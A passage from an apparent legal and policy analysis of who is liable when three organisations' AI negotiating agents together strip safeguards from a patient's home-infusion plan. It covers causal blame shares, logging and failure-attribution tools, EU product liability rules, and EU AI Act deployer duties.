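| Hospital, insurer, home care | 2, 3, 4 | Insurer's |
| Hospital, home care, insurer | 2, 3, 4 | Home-care company's |
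| Insurer, hospital, home care | 1, 3, 4 | Hospital's |
| Insurer, home care, hospital | 1, 2, 4 | Hospital's |
| Home care, hospital, insurer | 1, 3, 4 | Hospital's |
| Home care, insurer, hospital | 1, 2, 4 | Hospital's |

The hospital's cut triggers the harm in four of the six possible orders, and the insurer's and the home-care company's cuts trigger it in one each. Their shares of the loss are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the hospital pays €200,000 and the other two pay €50,000 each.

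The hospital pays more than the half it would owe if the shares were proportional to the points, because the other two cuts add up to only 2 and cannot cause the harm without the hospital's. The hospital's cut is the only but-for cause in Version D, so a court that relied on the but-for test alone would make the hospital pay everything. The other two cuts pass the NESS test because each is enough to cause the harm when combined with the hospital's.

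Friedenberg and Halpern adopted three requirements for dividing blame, and the Shapley value is the only method that meets all of them. The individual shares must add up to the group's total blame, and renaming the parties must not change their shares. If a party contributes at least as much to every possible group in one situation as in another, its share in the first situation must also be at least as large. Friedenberg and Halpern also mention work by Ferey and Dehez, who found that the Shapley value gave reasonable results for accidents in which several people's acts add to the damage in sequence, and that these results matched some existing court decisions.

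The calculation still depends on judgment. Someone has to assign the points, which medical experts may disagree about, and decide which acts to count. Suppose the calculation for Version B includes the physician's approval, without which the plan could not go ahead. If the hospital is responsible for both the missing test and the approval, the harm requires the hospital's conduct and at least one other cut. The shares then become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, as in Version D. But each agent's acceptance was also necessary. If all three acceptances count, every owner is essential and the shares return to one third each. Lawyers for the three owners would therefore have good reason to argue about which acts to count.

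### Why a causal share is not a share of the fault

The hospital's two-thirds share in Version D measures how much its cut contributed to the harm, not how badly the hospital behaved. Suppose its doctors had carefully considered the second blood test and reasonably decided that this patient did not need it, while the insurer had refused the four extra days in breach of its own medical guidelines. The hospital would have the largest causal share but no fault, so it would owe nothing under negligence law. If the home-care company had also been careless, it and the insurer would be liable for the loss despite their smaller causal shares.

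When several parties are at fault, American courts may consider each party's degree of fault and the strength of its causal connection to the harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Shapley value can help with only the causal part of that judgment unless the calculation also includes some measure of fault.

Friedenberg and Halpern's theory does include one, the cost of acting differently. They begin with an earlier formula by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner for one person's blame. In simplified form:

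blame = increase in the probability of harm × (N − extra cost of the safer choice) / N

N is a number larger than any of the costs, and it determines how much the costs matter. Suppose each cut raised the chance of late detection by 30 percentage points. Keeping the safeguards would have cost the hospital €100 for the blood test, the home-care company €1,000 for the nurse checks and the insurer €4,000 for the hospital days. With N set at €10,000, the degree of blame is 0.297 for the hospital, 0.27 for the home-care company and 0.18 for the insurer. The hospital's is highest because its safeguard would have cost the least to keep.

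This resembles the ordinary legal idea that ignoring a cheap precaution is more careless than ignoring an expensive one. But the result depends heavily on N. If N were €5,000, the insurer's figure would fall to 0.06. A court would need a reason to choose one value over another, which the theory does not provide.

The single-person formula also fails when everyone expects others to cause the harm anyway. In Friedenberg and Halpern's example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and the fish will die out if at least 10 overfish. Each expects 10 others to overfish and so believes that holding back would make almost no difference. Under the formula, each therefore receives almost no blame. The owners in Version B could make the same excuse if each had good reason to expect two cuts from the others.

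Friedenberg and Halpern first assess the blame of the whole group, which depends on how easily its members could have coordinated to avoid the harm, and then divide that blame using the Shapley value. Fishermen with no common language would receive little blame, but much more if they could easily have agreed on limits. The agents in the home-infusion case were already exchanging messages, so one of them could easily have asked about the combined effect of the cuts. That supports a high degree of blame for the three owners together, even though none could be sure of preventing the harm alone.

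They also describe a seven-member committee. Everyone agrees that a bill should pass, but five members vote against it, so it falls short of the four votes it needs. One member who had a lot to lose by switching sides receives a blame score of 0.073, while another with the same beliefs but less to lose receives 0.120. A member who voted for the bill still receives 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. By the same reasoning, an owner that kept its own safeguard might deserve a little blame for silently accepting the other two cuts, but negligence law would not make it pay unless it had a duty to object.

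Friedenberg and Halpern assume that each participant acts only once, whereas negotiating agents make many offers in turn. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) extends the analysis to series of decisions and finds that the Shapley value does not always give an agent less blame for behaving better. A hospital that improved its agent's instructions could, in principle, receive a larger share of the blame, which would be a problem for a liability rule meant to encourage care.

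Some philosophers doubt that shared blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared a group's conduct to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The three cuts may have combined in the same way, since each could have been harmless with the other two safeguards in place. A court dividing €300,000 would still have to choose figures, and equal shares are easier to defend than precise percentages when the medical evidence doesn't show how much harm each cut caused.

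## What can an injured person prove, and against whom?

The patient in the home-infusion case knows that an infection returned and nobody caught it in time, but not which agent gave up which safeguard, what the owners had told their agents, or whether a better-designed agent would have objected. The three owners and the makers of their agents hold nearly all of that evidence, which makes a negligence claim hard to prove. A claim against a maker may be easier from 9 December 2026, when new EU rules on defective products, including software, begin to apply.

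### What each owner's records leave out

Each owner can keep its own agent's instructions and written reasoning, and every message the agent sent or received, but cannot see the other agents' instructions or reasoning. The insurer's records might show that the hospital's agent dropped the second blood test, but not whether the hospital had told its agent that the test could be skipped. The patient needs all three owners' records, and each owner has a reason to withhold whatever makes it look bad.

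In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing material matters. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had AI models identify the part of the system responsible and the step at which failure became inevitable. With complete records, one method named the right part in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the system descriptions and the information each agent had received, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. An owner studying another owner's agent is in a similar position, because it sees the agent's messages but not what prompted them.

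The makers hold other evidence. Members of IMDA's working group noted that an expert can examine ordinary program code, at some expense, if the developer hands it over. An AI model is harder to examine because its behaviour also depends on its training data, and nobody can say how much data is enough to train a model properly. Some members thought a claimant would find it almost impossible to identify what went wrong. Others replied that complicated evidence is not new and that the common law could adapt gradually.

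An agent's written reasoning may not show why it acted, as IMDA's group warned, because a model produces this text in the same way as its other output. If the hospital's agent had written that it was dropping the test to save money, the patient's lawyer would certainly quote it. A court could use that statement, much as it uses a witness's account of their own motives, but should not treat it as a confession. The patient can prove who made each cut from the messages alone.

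### What a usable record would contain

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record each time one agent hands something to another. The record would include the agent's identity, instructions, output and developer. Chen and colleagues also recorded everything the agent had been given at that point, its use of tools and its configuration. The table combines these lists and adds the owner's name, the limits the owner set and any human approval, because these matter when the agents have different owners.

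| Entry | Example from the home-infusion case | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, owner, maker and version | The insurer's agent and the model it used that day | Whom the patient can sue |
| Instructions and limits | Whether the hospital's agent had to consult a clinician | Whether an owner was careless |
| Information available to the agent | A draft plan that had already lost two safeguards | What the agent could have taken into account |
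| Message or change | A reduction to one nurse check a day | Which agent introduced a term |
| Tools used and their results | A search of medical guidelines | Whether the agent relied on bad information |
| Human approval | The one-line summary the physician read | Whether the approval was a real check |

Such a record would solve Version C, in which one agent miscopied the number of nurse checks and nobody could tell which agent it was. The agent at fault would be the one that received a draft with three checks and sent out a draft with one. The patient would then not need the special rules on alternative causation. The record would help less in Version B, where everyone knows who made each cut and the dispute is over which cuts count as causes.

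Someone also has to keep the record honestly. An owner could alter its own log after an injury, but a court could detect this if the other owners or the negotiation platform had kept copies. The EU AI Act requires some deployers to keep logs.

### Agent identity and signed mandates

A log entry by "care-agent-7" is of little use if nobody can link that name to a company. Srinivasan therefore wants every agent to have a verifiable identity that leads back to its developer. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative with identity and authentication among its main research priorities. NIST has also published a concept paper on adapting existing identity standards to agents. This work is groundwork for a standard and does not yet give an injured person a register for looking up an agent.

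Progress on logging is more concrete. OpenTelemetry, a project that develops common formats for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording agents' actions, decisions and use of tools. Two companies that adopted them could combine their logs fairly easily. But as Srinivasan points out, no law requires companies to use these conventions.

Payment systems offer a way to prove what an owner authorized. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a shopper can digitally sign a mandate stating what an agent may buy. The signature makes it hard for the shopper to deny giving that authority, or for anyone to change the mandate's terms unnoticed.

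A hospital could sign a similar mandate before treatment talks, allowing its agent to give up one safeguard but not two. Even in the home-infusion case, where every agent obeyed its instructions, a signed mandate would help the patient prove that the hospital's limits were too loose, because the hospital could not later claim that it had set stricter ones.

### Can software find the agent that caused a failure?

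Complete records may be too long for anyone to read closely. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could search them instead. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each failure, human experts identified the earliest decisive error, meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent about 84 hours on this work, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their cases.

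The models' best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Results have improved considerably since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and works backwards through handoffs between agents and through numbers or phrases that recur in their messages. An AI model then examines the connected steps in detail, along with a short summary of the rest. Chen and colleagues instead corrected a suspicious step and reran the system from there to see whether the outcome changed.

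Luo and colleagues also tested their method on *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of long records of naturally occurring failures, each reviewed by people.

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Luo and colleagues with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Full records with reruns, Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA, Luo and colleagues with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

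The two Who&When results are not strictly comparable because Luo and colleagues always gave the model the correct answer to the task that the agents had failed, while the 2025 figures average runs with and without that answer. The LongRCA records average 156 steps, and even allowing a margin of five steps either way raised the score only to 36.2%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise found that six leading models had trouble locating errors in long records, though longer records did not make it harder to detect that an error existed.

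Some published scores are much higher. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026, *ReCast*) trained a system on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. The system found the right step in 91.4% of the remaining cases. When they trained it on other data, it scored 45.4% and 33.3% on the two parts of the original Who&When.

Scores on Who&When Pro need particular caution because its creators inserted the errors deliberately, which can leave clues to where they are. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of its records from one agent system. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these records did at least as well as that rule, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. Xu and Gao did not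 test ReCast, so it is unclear how far its score depends on such clues.

Most of these tests also assume that only one agent is at fault. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that other researchers think this assumption is often wrong. On a benchmark where several agents could be at fault, the method in *AgentSoV* (2026) identified exactly the right set of agents in 46.8% of cases. GPT-5.5, working through each record step by step, did so in 8.3%, about the same as random guessing.

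### Would that accuracy satisfy a court?

Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not. A method that identifies the right agent 69.6% of the time doesn't by itself establish that a particular hospital's agent probably caused an injury, because that figure is an average over research and web-browsing tasks by teams of agents. American federal judges also consider a method's known error rate before they let an expert rely on it, and this one identifies the wrong agent in about three cases out of ten.

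*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an automated method for tracing a failure can identify the right agent but the wrong step. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know which agent to inspect, but a court has to decide whether a particular act was wrongful.

The choice of definition also matters. In Version A of the home-infusion case, restoring any one of the three safeguards would have saved the patient. Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest decisive error, so if the insurer's agent cut a safeguard first, the insurer would take all the blame. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the failure to a later participant if that participant had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. Under their rule, the hospital would be responsible, because its physician approved the plan. Even a perfectly accurate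 program could attribute the same failure to either organisation, depending on the rule it used, while the law could treat all three cuts as causes.

These tools are better for finding evidence than for serving as evidence. A program could pick out ten suspicious messages from several thousand, and an expert could check them. In Version C, once someone finds the draft in which three nurse checks became one, the court can see the mistake for itself and doesn't need to know how often the program is right.

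### Suing the makers in the European Union

The patient can avoid proving carelessness by suing a manufacturer. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the injuries it causes even if the manufacturer took every reasonable care. The Directive covers products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December).

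A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, and many countries are late. A late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished the necessary legislation. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament.

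The Directive expressly treats software as a product. Under its introductory notes, this applies regardless of how the software reaches the customer, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

A company also counts as a manufacturer if it sells someone else's agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, or if it develops a product for its own use. A hospital that built its own negotiating agent could therefore face a claim as a manufacturer, while one that rented an agent sold under the software company's brand normally could not. The developer of the underlying AI model may also be liable if the model was a defective component that made the agent defective.

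#### Which losses count?

Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses. The home-care company could not use it to recover the money it lost on nurse visits that its agent sold for €6, and a consumer whose agent paid too much for a car could not use it to recover the excess.

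The home-infusion patient qualifies because the loss results from an injury. If €200,000 of the loss is medical bills and lost earnings, the Directive covers that part in full. National law determines whether the patient can also recover the other €100,000 for pain and suffering.

Someone who has legally taken over an injured person's claim may also bring it. If the health insurer paid for the patient's later treatment, it might be able to sue the makers for that cost, even though its own agent shortened the hospital stay.

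#### Evidence and presumptions

The patient still has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. But once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Trade secrecy does not automatically prevent disclosure, though the court can take steps to keep the information confidential. The court can also order the maker to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

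The court must presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence it was supposed to disclose.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the patient establishes a defect and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume causation. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make the rule on excessive difficulty easier to invoke, which may conflict with the Directive.

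These rules would help the patient a great deal in obtaining a maker's test results and design documents, but less in obtaining evidence of the negotiation itself. The duty to disclose applies to the defendant, so if the patient sues only the maker of the hospital's agent, the Directive does not give access to the insurer's logs. The duty also covers only existing evidence, so a maker that never recorded the exchanges has no record of them to hand over.

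#### Several makers, one injury

Two or more makers liable for the same injury are jointly and severally liable. A maker cannot reduce what it owes the patient because someone else, such as a careless hospital, contributed to the harm, and it cannot use a contract term to limit its liability to the patient. A warning in the hospital's contract that agents behave unpredictably might affect who finally bears the loss, but not whether the patient can recover damages.

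This helps the patient considerably if the home-care company is insolvent. The patient only has to prove that one solvent maker supplied a defective agent that caused the injury. The main difficulty is finding a defect when all three agents did exactly what their makers intended.

### Is it a defect to mishandle a foreseeable counterpart?

An agent that works as designed can still have a defective design. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other factors, the foreseeable effects of other products likely to be used with it, including products connected to it. Insurers' and home-care companies' agents are clearly such products, since a hospital buys a negotiating agent to deal with them. Its maker should expect those agents to press for shorter stays and fewer visits.

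The patient could argue that the hospital's agent was defective because it assessed each safeguard separately and failed to detect that all three had been removed. A better design would have included the clinician check that the hospital failed to require. The agent's maker might reply that the hospital decides what its agent may give up, and that nobody can test an agent against every possible counterpart.

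The maker's reply is weak if it sold the agent specifically for negotiating treatment plans, because the same check would work against any counterpart and an agent sold without it looks defective. The maker would have a much better defence if the agent included the check and the hospital had turned it off. The maker might also succeed if it had sold a general-purpose agent that the hospital adapted for treatment plans, unless that use was foreseeable.

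The other two makers have stronger defenses. People can reasonably expect an insurer's agent to apply the insurer's rules correctly, but perhaps not to judge whether a whole treatment plan is safe. The position of the home-care agent's maker is less clear, because that agent chose how often nurses would check a patient who was leaving hospital early.

The maker of the hospital's agent could raise two more defences. The first is that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This would be hard to argue for an agent sold in 2027, because published experiments had already shown teams of agents failing to check their combined work. Finland plans not to allow this defence, according to Reed Smith. The second is that the extra check would have changed nothing, because a physician approved the plan anyway. But the physician had read only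 one line, and if the agent wrote that line, the misleading summary may be a second defect.

An injured person could go further and argue that the maker of the hospital's agent is also liable for defects in the insurer's agent. The Directive defines a component broadly enough to include something merely connected to a product, and a maker can be liable for a component if the maker consented to the connection. On a literal reading, the insurer's agent might become a component of the hospital's agent during the talks. A court would probably resist this conclusion, because the insurer's agent was working for the other side. It makes more sense to ask whether the hospital's agent could deal safely with the insurer's.

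### American law and agents that meet only at run time

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Under the component-parts doctrine, the maker of a sound component is generally not liable for a dangerous finished product unless the maker played a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design. For example, a company that sells sound bolts would generally not be liable for a badly designed crane that uses them.

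Srinivasan argues that this doctrine fits agents poorly because it assumes that someone chose the parts in advance. Agents may select one another while running. If one agent passes work to two others and the combination causes harm, a court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer had "assembled" a product from parts it did not know about.

The home-infusion case fits even less well, because no agent was in charge of the others. Each maker could argue that its own agent was sound and that it did not help design the combination. If a court accepted these arguments from all three, nobody would be liable for the combination as a product. A company that ran the negotiation platform would most closely resemble an assembler, especially if its rules let agents agree on a plan without reviewing all of it.

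The patient would do better to argue that the hospital's agent was a defective finished product. Many states require a plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. An obvious alternative here is a rule that the agent consult a clinician after several cuts. The patient could not rely on the Directive's presumptions, but American pre-trial procedure allows parties to demand documents from outsiders as well as defendants, so the patient would have a better chance of obtaining all three owners' logs.

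### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive does not help the patient sue an insurer or home-care company that only used an agent. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, including claims against deployers, but withdrew it in 2025. According to the law firm Covington & Burling, the proposal covered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some circumstances, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did or failed to do.

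That presumption would have done little for the home-infusion patient, who would first have had to prove that an owner was at fault. It would then have linked that fault to the conduct of the owner's agent, but that link is already clear because every agent followed its instructions. It would not have helped with the patient's main difficulty, which is proving that the cuts delayed detection of the infection.

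The disclosure rules could have been more valuable, because the patient might have used them to find out what the insurer had told its agent to do, if that agent counted as a high-risk AI system. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for trying again. But *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back. For now, a patient who wants an owner's records has to rely on national court procedure and on whatever logs other laws require the owner to keep.

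## What does the EU AI Act require of each deployer?

The EU AI Act will require only deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep their agents' logs, supervise the agents and explain decisions based on their output. Each deployer answers only for its own system, so in the home-infusion case, the hospital, the insurer and the home-care company could all comply without anyone examining the whole treatment plan.

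### When the duties begin

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect six days earlier. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current text.

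The high-risk rules don't apply to an agent already on the market on its start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the agent is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A private hospital could therefore buy an existing agent in November 2027 and use it for years with none of these duties. But providers often replace the model inside an agent, and a regulator might treat that as a significant change.

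### How an agent becomes high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must pass an independent safety assessment before sale under a law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices. A stand-alone system is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as employment, policing and access to essential services.

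Whether an agent is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, judging by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Describing the agent vaguely does not help a provider avoid the category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent marketed for almost any task counts as high-risk unless the provider clearly and consistently rules out high-risk uses. Adding a human reviewer does not change an agent's purpose, so the physician's approval would not take the hospital's agent out of the category.

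An Annex III system can be exempt from high-risk classification if it does only minor work, such as sorting documents or preparing material for someone else's assessment. The exemption doesn't cover profiling, which means automatically evaluating a person's characteristics, such as their health. A negotiating agent is unlikely to qualify, because it settles terms itself and may have to judge how ill the patient is.

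The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow them. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

### Is the insurer's agent high-risk?

Two entries in Annex III might cover an agent that refuses to pay for four days in hospital. Point 5(a) concerns essential public benefits and services, including healthcare. It covers systems that public authorities use, or that others use on their behalf, to decide who is eligible or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit. Refusing hospital days looks like reducing a healthcare service, but point 5(a) also depends on who refuses them. Under the European Commission's draft, a private company acts on an authority's behalf only if the authority has delegated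 work to it or asked for its help in specific cases. A private insurer deciding what its own policy covers acts for itself, so point 5(a) does not apply.

The answer changes if the insurer is a public health fund, or a private company that runs public cover for the state. The draft names sickness benefits and healthcare services among the benefits concerned. It also classes as high-risk a system that only decides whether an outside body should examine an application for healthcare more closely. The draft leaves out systems that assess companies' claims for reimbursement, but a public fund would have a weak case for relying on that exclusion here, even though the request came from the hospital. The hospital had not yet provided the four days, and the agent was deciding whether this patient would get them.

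Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for people's life and health insurance, whether the insurer is public or private. This clearly includes software that sets premiums or decides whom to insure. But the draft leaves out claims management, which is software that checks whether a claim is valid under the policy or calculates how much to pay. Prior authorization is closer to claims management than to deciding whom to insure, because it applies the terms of an existing policy to a customer who is already ill, although it comes before treatment and claims usually come after.

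The opposite view is also defensible, because the draft defines risk assessment as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to "offer, deny, revoke or deliver" insurance services, including full or partial coverage. The insurer's agent would fit this definition quite well if it predicted how likely this patient was to relapse and refused the days on that basis, but not if it simply allowed six days for every infection of this type. The patient could not tell which the agent had done without seeing its instructions.

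A private insurer's agent is therefore probably not high-risk. This is odd, because the Act's heaviest duties apply to software that prices a policy but may not apply to software that shortens a sick person's hospital stay.

### The other two agents

A public hospital may count as a public authority. Its agent gave up a blood test that the hospital had first requested, which arguably reduced a healthcare service under point 5(a). The hospital would answer that choosing tests is a clinical matter, not a decision about eligibility. Any hospital's agent could also be high-risk through Annex I if device law treats it as a medical device that needs an independent assessment.

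The home-care company's agent sets the alarm limits on the infusion pump. Under the amended Act, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, or if its failure would endanger health. Alarm limits seem to meet both tests, and it does not matter that the company bought the agent separately from the pump.

That does not necessarily bring the agent's bargaining over nurse checks under the rules. For credit scoring, the draft limits the assessment of a system with several purposes to the high-risk one. If the same approach applied here, the requirements would cover how the agent sets alarms but not how it cut three daily checks to one. The draft does treat a system that local authorities use to allocate home-care hours as high-risk, but that example does not cover a private company deciding for itself.

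| Agent | Possible route | High-risk? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurer's | Point 5(c) | Probably not | None |
| Public insurer's | Point 5(a) | Probably | 2 December 2027 |
| Public hospital's | Point 5(a) | Arguable | 2 December 2027 |
| Any hospital's | Medical device | Depends on device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Home-care company's | Safety component of the pump | Probably, if the pump needs independent assessment | 2 August 2028 |

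The duties described below apply to a deployer only if its agent is high-risk. To show the most these duties could achieve, we assume that all three agents are high-risk under Annex III.

### Instructions and input data

Article 26 requires each deployer to take measures to ensure that it follows the provider's instructions for using its system. Those instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the oversight it needs and any foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. The provider of an agent built to bargain with insurers' agents should therefore warn hospitals how those agents may affect a plan.

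If the maker's instructions require a clinician to check any plan with more than one cut, the hospital breaches Article 26 by ignoring them. But if the instructions leave out the danger, the hospital can follow them fully and still send the patient home with too little protection.

Deployers must also ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that they control it. Input data includes anything the system receives and bases its output on, so every offer from the insurer's agent is input to the hospital's agent. The hospital has to supply the right patient's current records, but it does not have to verify the home-care company's claim that one visit a day is enough, because it does not control what the company's agent sends. The duty therefore does not cover inputs from the other side, which are likely to be the least reliable in a negotiation.

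### Human oversight of one agent at a time

Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 gives the provider a matching duty to build the system so that these people can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay alert to the temptation to trust its output too readily
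- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The physician in the home-infusion case had the competence to judge the plan and the authority to reject it, but nobody can interpret a treatment plan correctly from one line. If the agent could have shown more and the hospital did not arrange for the physician to see it, the hospital probably failed to provide the necessary support. If the agent could produce only one line, its maker probably breached Article 14.

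Even with a better display, the physician would control only the hospital's side. The physician could have ordered the blood test or refused the whole plan, but could not have overridden the insurer's agent and restored the four days. Someone at the insurer might have had that power without knowing that the test had been dropped. Article 14 does not require the people overseeing different parties' agents to communicate.

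Under Article 14, human oversight can mean watching the agent and being able to intervene, without approving each decision. Only certain biometric identification systems need separate confirmation by two people before anyone acts on the result. Watching and intervening are difficult if the agents finish negotiating in seconds.

The Commission may relax Article 14 for AI in regulated products if the product's own safety rules protect people equally well. It cannot relax Article 26, so deployers would still have to assign competent people to oversee the AI.

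### Monitoring, logs and incident reports

A deployer must monitor its system as the instructions describe. If it has reason to think that the system may endanger people even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. For example, if nurses had already caught two relapses in patients discharged under similar plans, the hospital could not simply let its agent keep negotiating.

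Each deployer must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. This gives an injured patient a better chance of finding evidence, but a patient who first consults a lawyer a year after the relapse may find that two of the three owners have deleted their logs. The patient could argue that treatment decisions call for a longer period. The duty also does not entitle the patient to a copy of the logs, or require the three owners to record the talks in a compatible form.

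When a deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include those in which an AI system leads, even indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health. The provider must report the incident to the authorities within 15 days of either the provider or the deployer becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

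In the home-infusion case, the hospital would learn of the relapse when the patient returned. The insurer might see only a bill for a second admission. These duties don't require the hospital to tell the insurer, the home-care company or the makers of their agents about the relapse. The hospital's report would lead the maker of its own agent to investigate, and the maker could truthfully find that the agent had worked as designed.

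### What the patient can learn

Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that such a system is in use. The hospital would have to tell the patient that it was using an agent, but not that three agents had bargained over the plan.

Under Article 86, an affected person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where EU law already provides such a right, for example in the data protection rules on automated decisions. Regulation 2026/1744 did not postpone Article 86, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk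 do not start until December 2027, so the right probably has little effect before then.

Article 86 refers to a decision taken by "the deployer", but three agents settled this treatment plan. The most workable reading is that each owner made its own decision to accept the plan and must explain that decision. The hospital could then say that its agent dropped the blood test, the other two cuts came from other agents, and a physician approved the result. It could not explain why the insurer's agent refused ten days, because it never saw that agent's instructions or reasoning.

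A patient who obtained all three explanations would know why each owner made its cut, but would still have no explanation of the whole plan, because nobody had considered whether the remaining care was safe. To answer truthfully, the hospital would have to tell the patient this, and it might be the most useful thing the patient learned.

The rights to notice and explanation do not apply to a system that is high-risk only because of Annex I. If the home-care company's agent is high-risk only because of the pump, the company has to supervise the agent and keep its logs, but these provisions do not require it to give the patient notice or an explanation.

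### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before first using an Annex III system, some deployers must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for the insurance purposes in point 5(c). They must describe:

- the process in which they will use the system, and how long and how often they will use it
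- who is likely to be affected, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer then sends the results to the authorities.

In an honest Article 27 assessment, a public hospital would have to write that its agent bargains with insurers and home-care companies over patients' care. It would be hard to list the risks without asking what happens when several safeguards are lost at once. But Article 27 does not mention other parties' agents, and the provider's information about risks may not cover them.

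The assessment can also go out of date without the hospital noticing. A deployer may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases and must update it if the deployer thinks something in it has changed. If the insurer switches to an agent that bargains much harder, the risk to patients rises even though the hospital's own system has not changed.

The Commission's AI Office has to produce a template questionnaire for these assessments. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission planned the template for 2026, along with guidance on incident reporting and on duties between suppliers. Adding a question about which other organisations' agents the system will deal with would take little effort and would close part of this gap.

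### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on the much longer list of provider's duties if it does any of three things described in Article 25:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last of these could apply to a public hospital that used a general office agent to negotiate patients' care. It could also apply to the home-care company if it connected an agent sold for scheduling nurses to the infusion pump and let the agent set the alarms.

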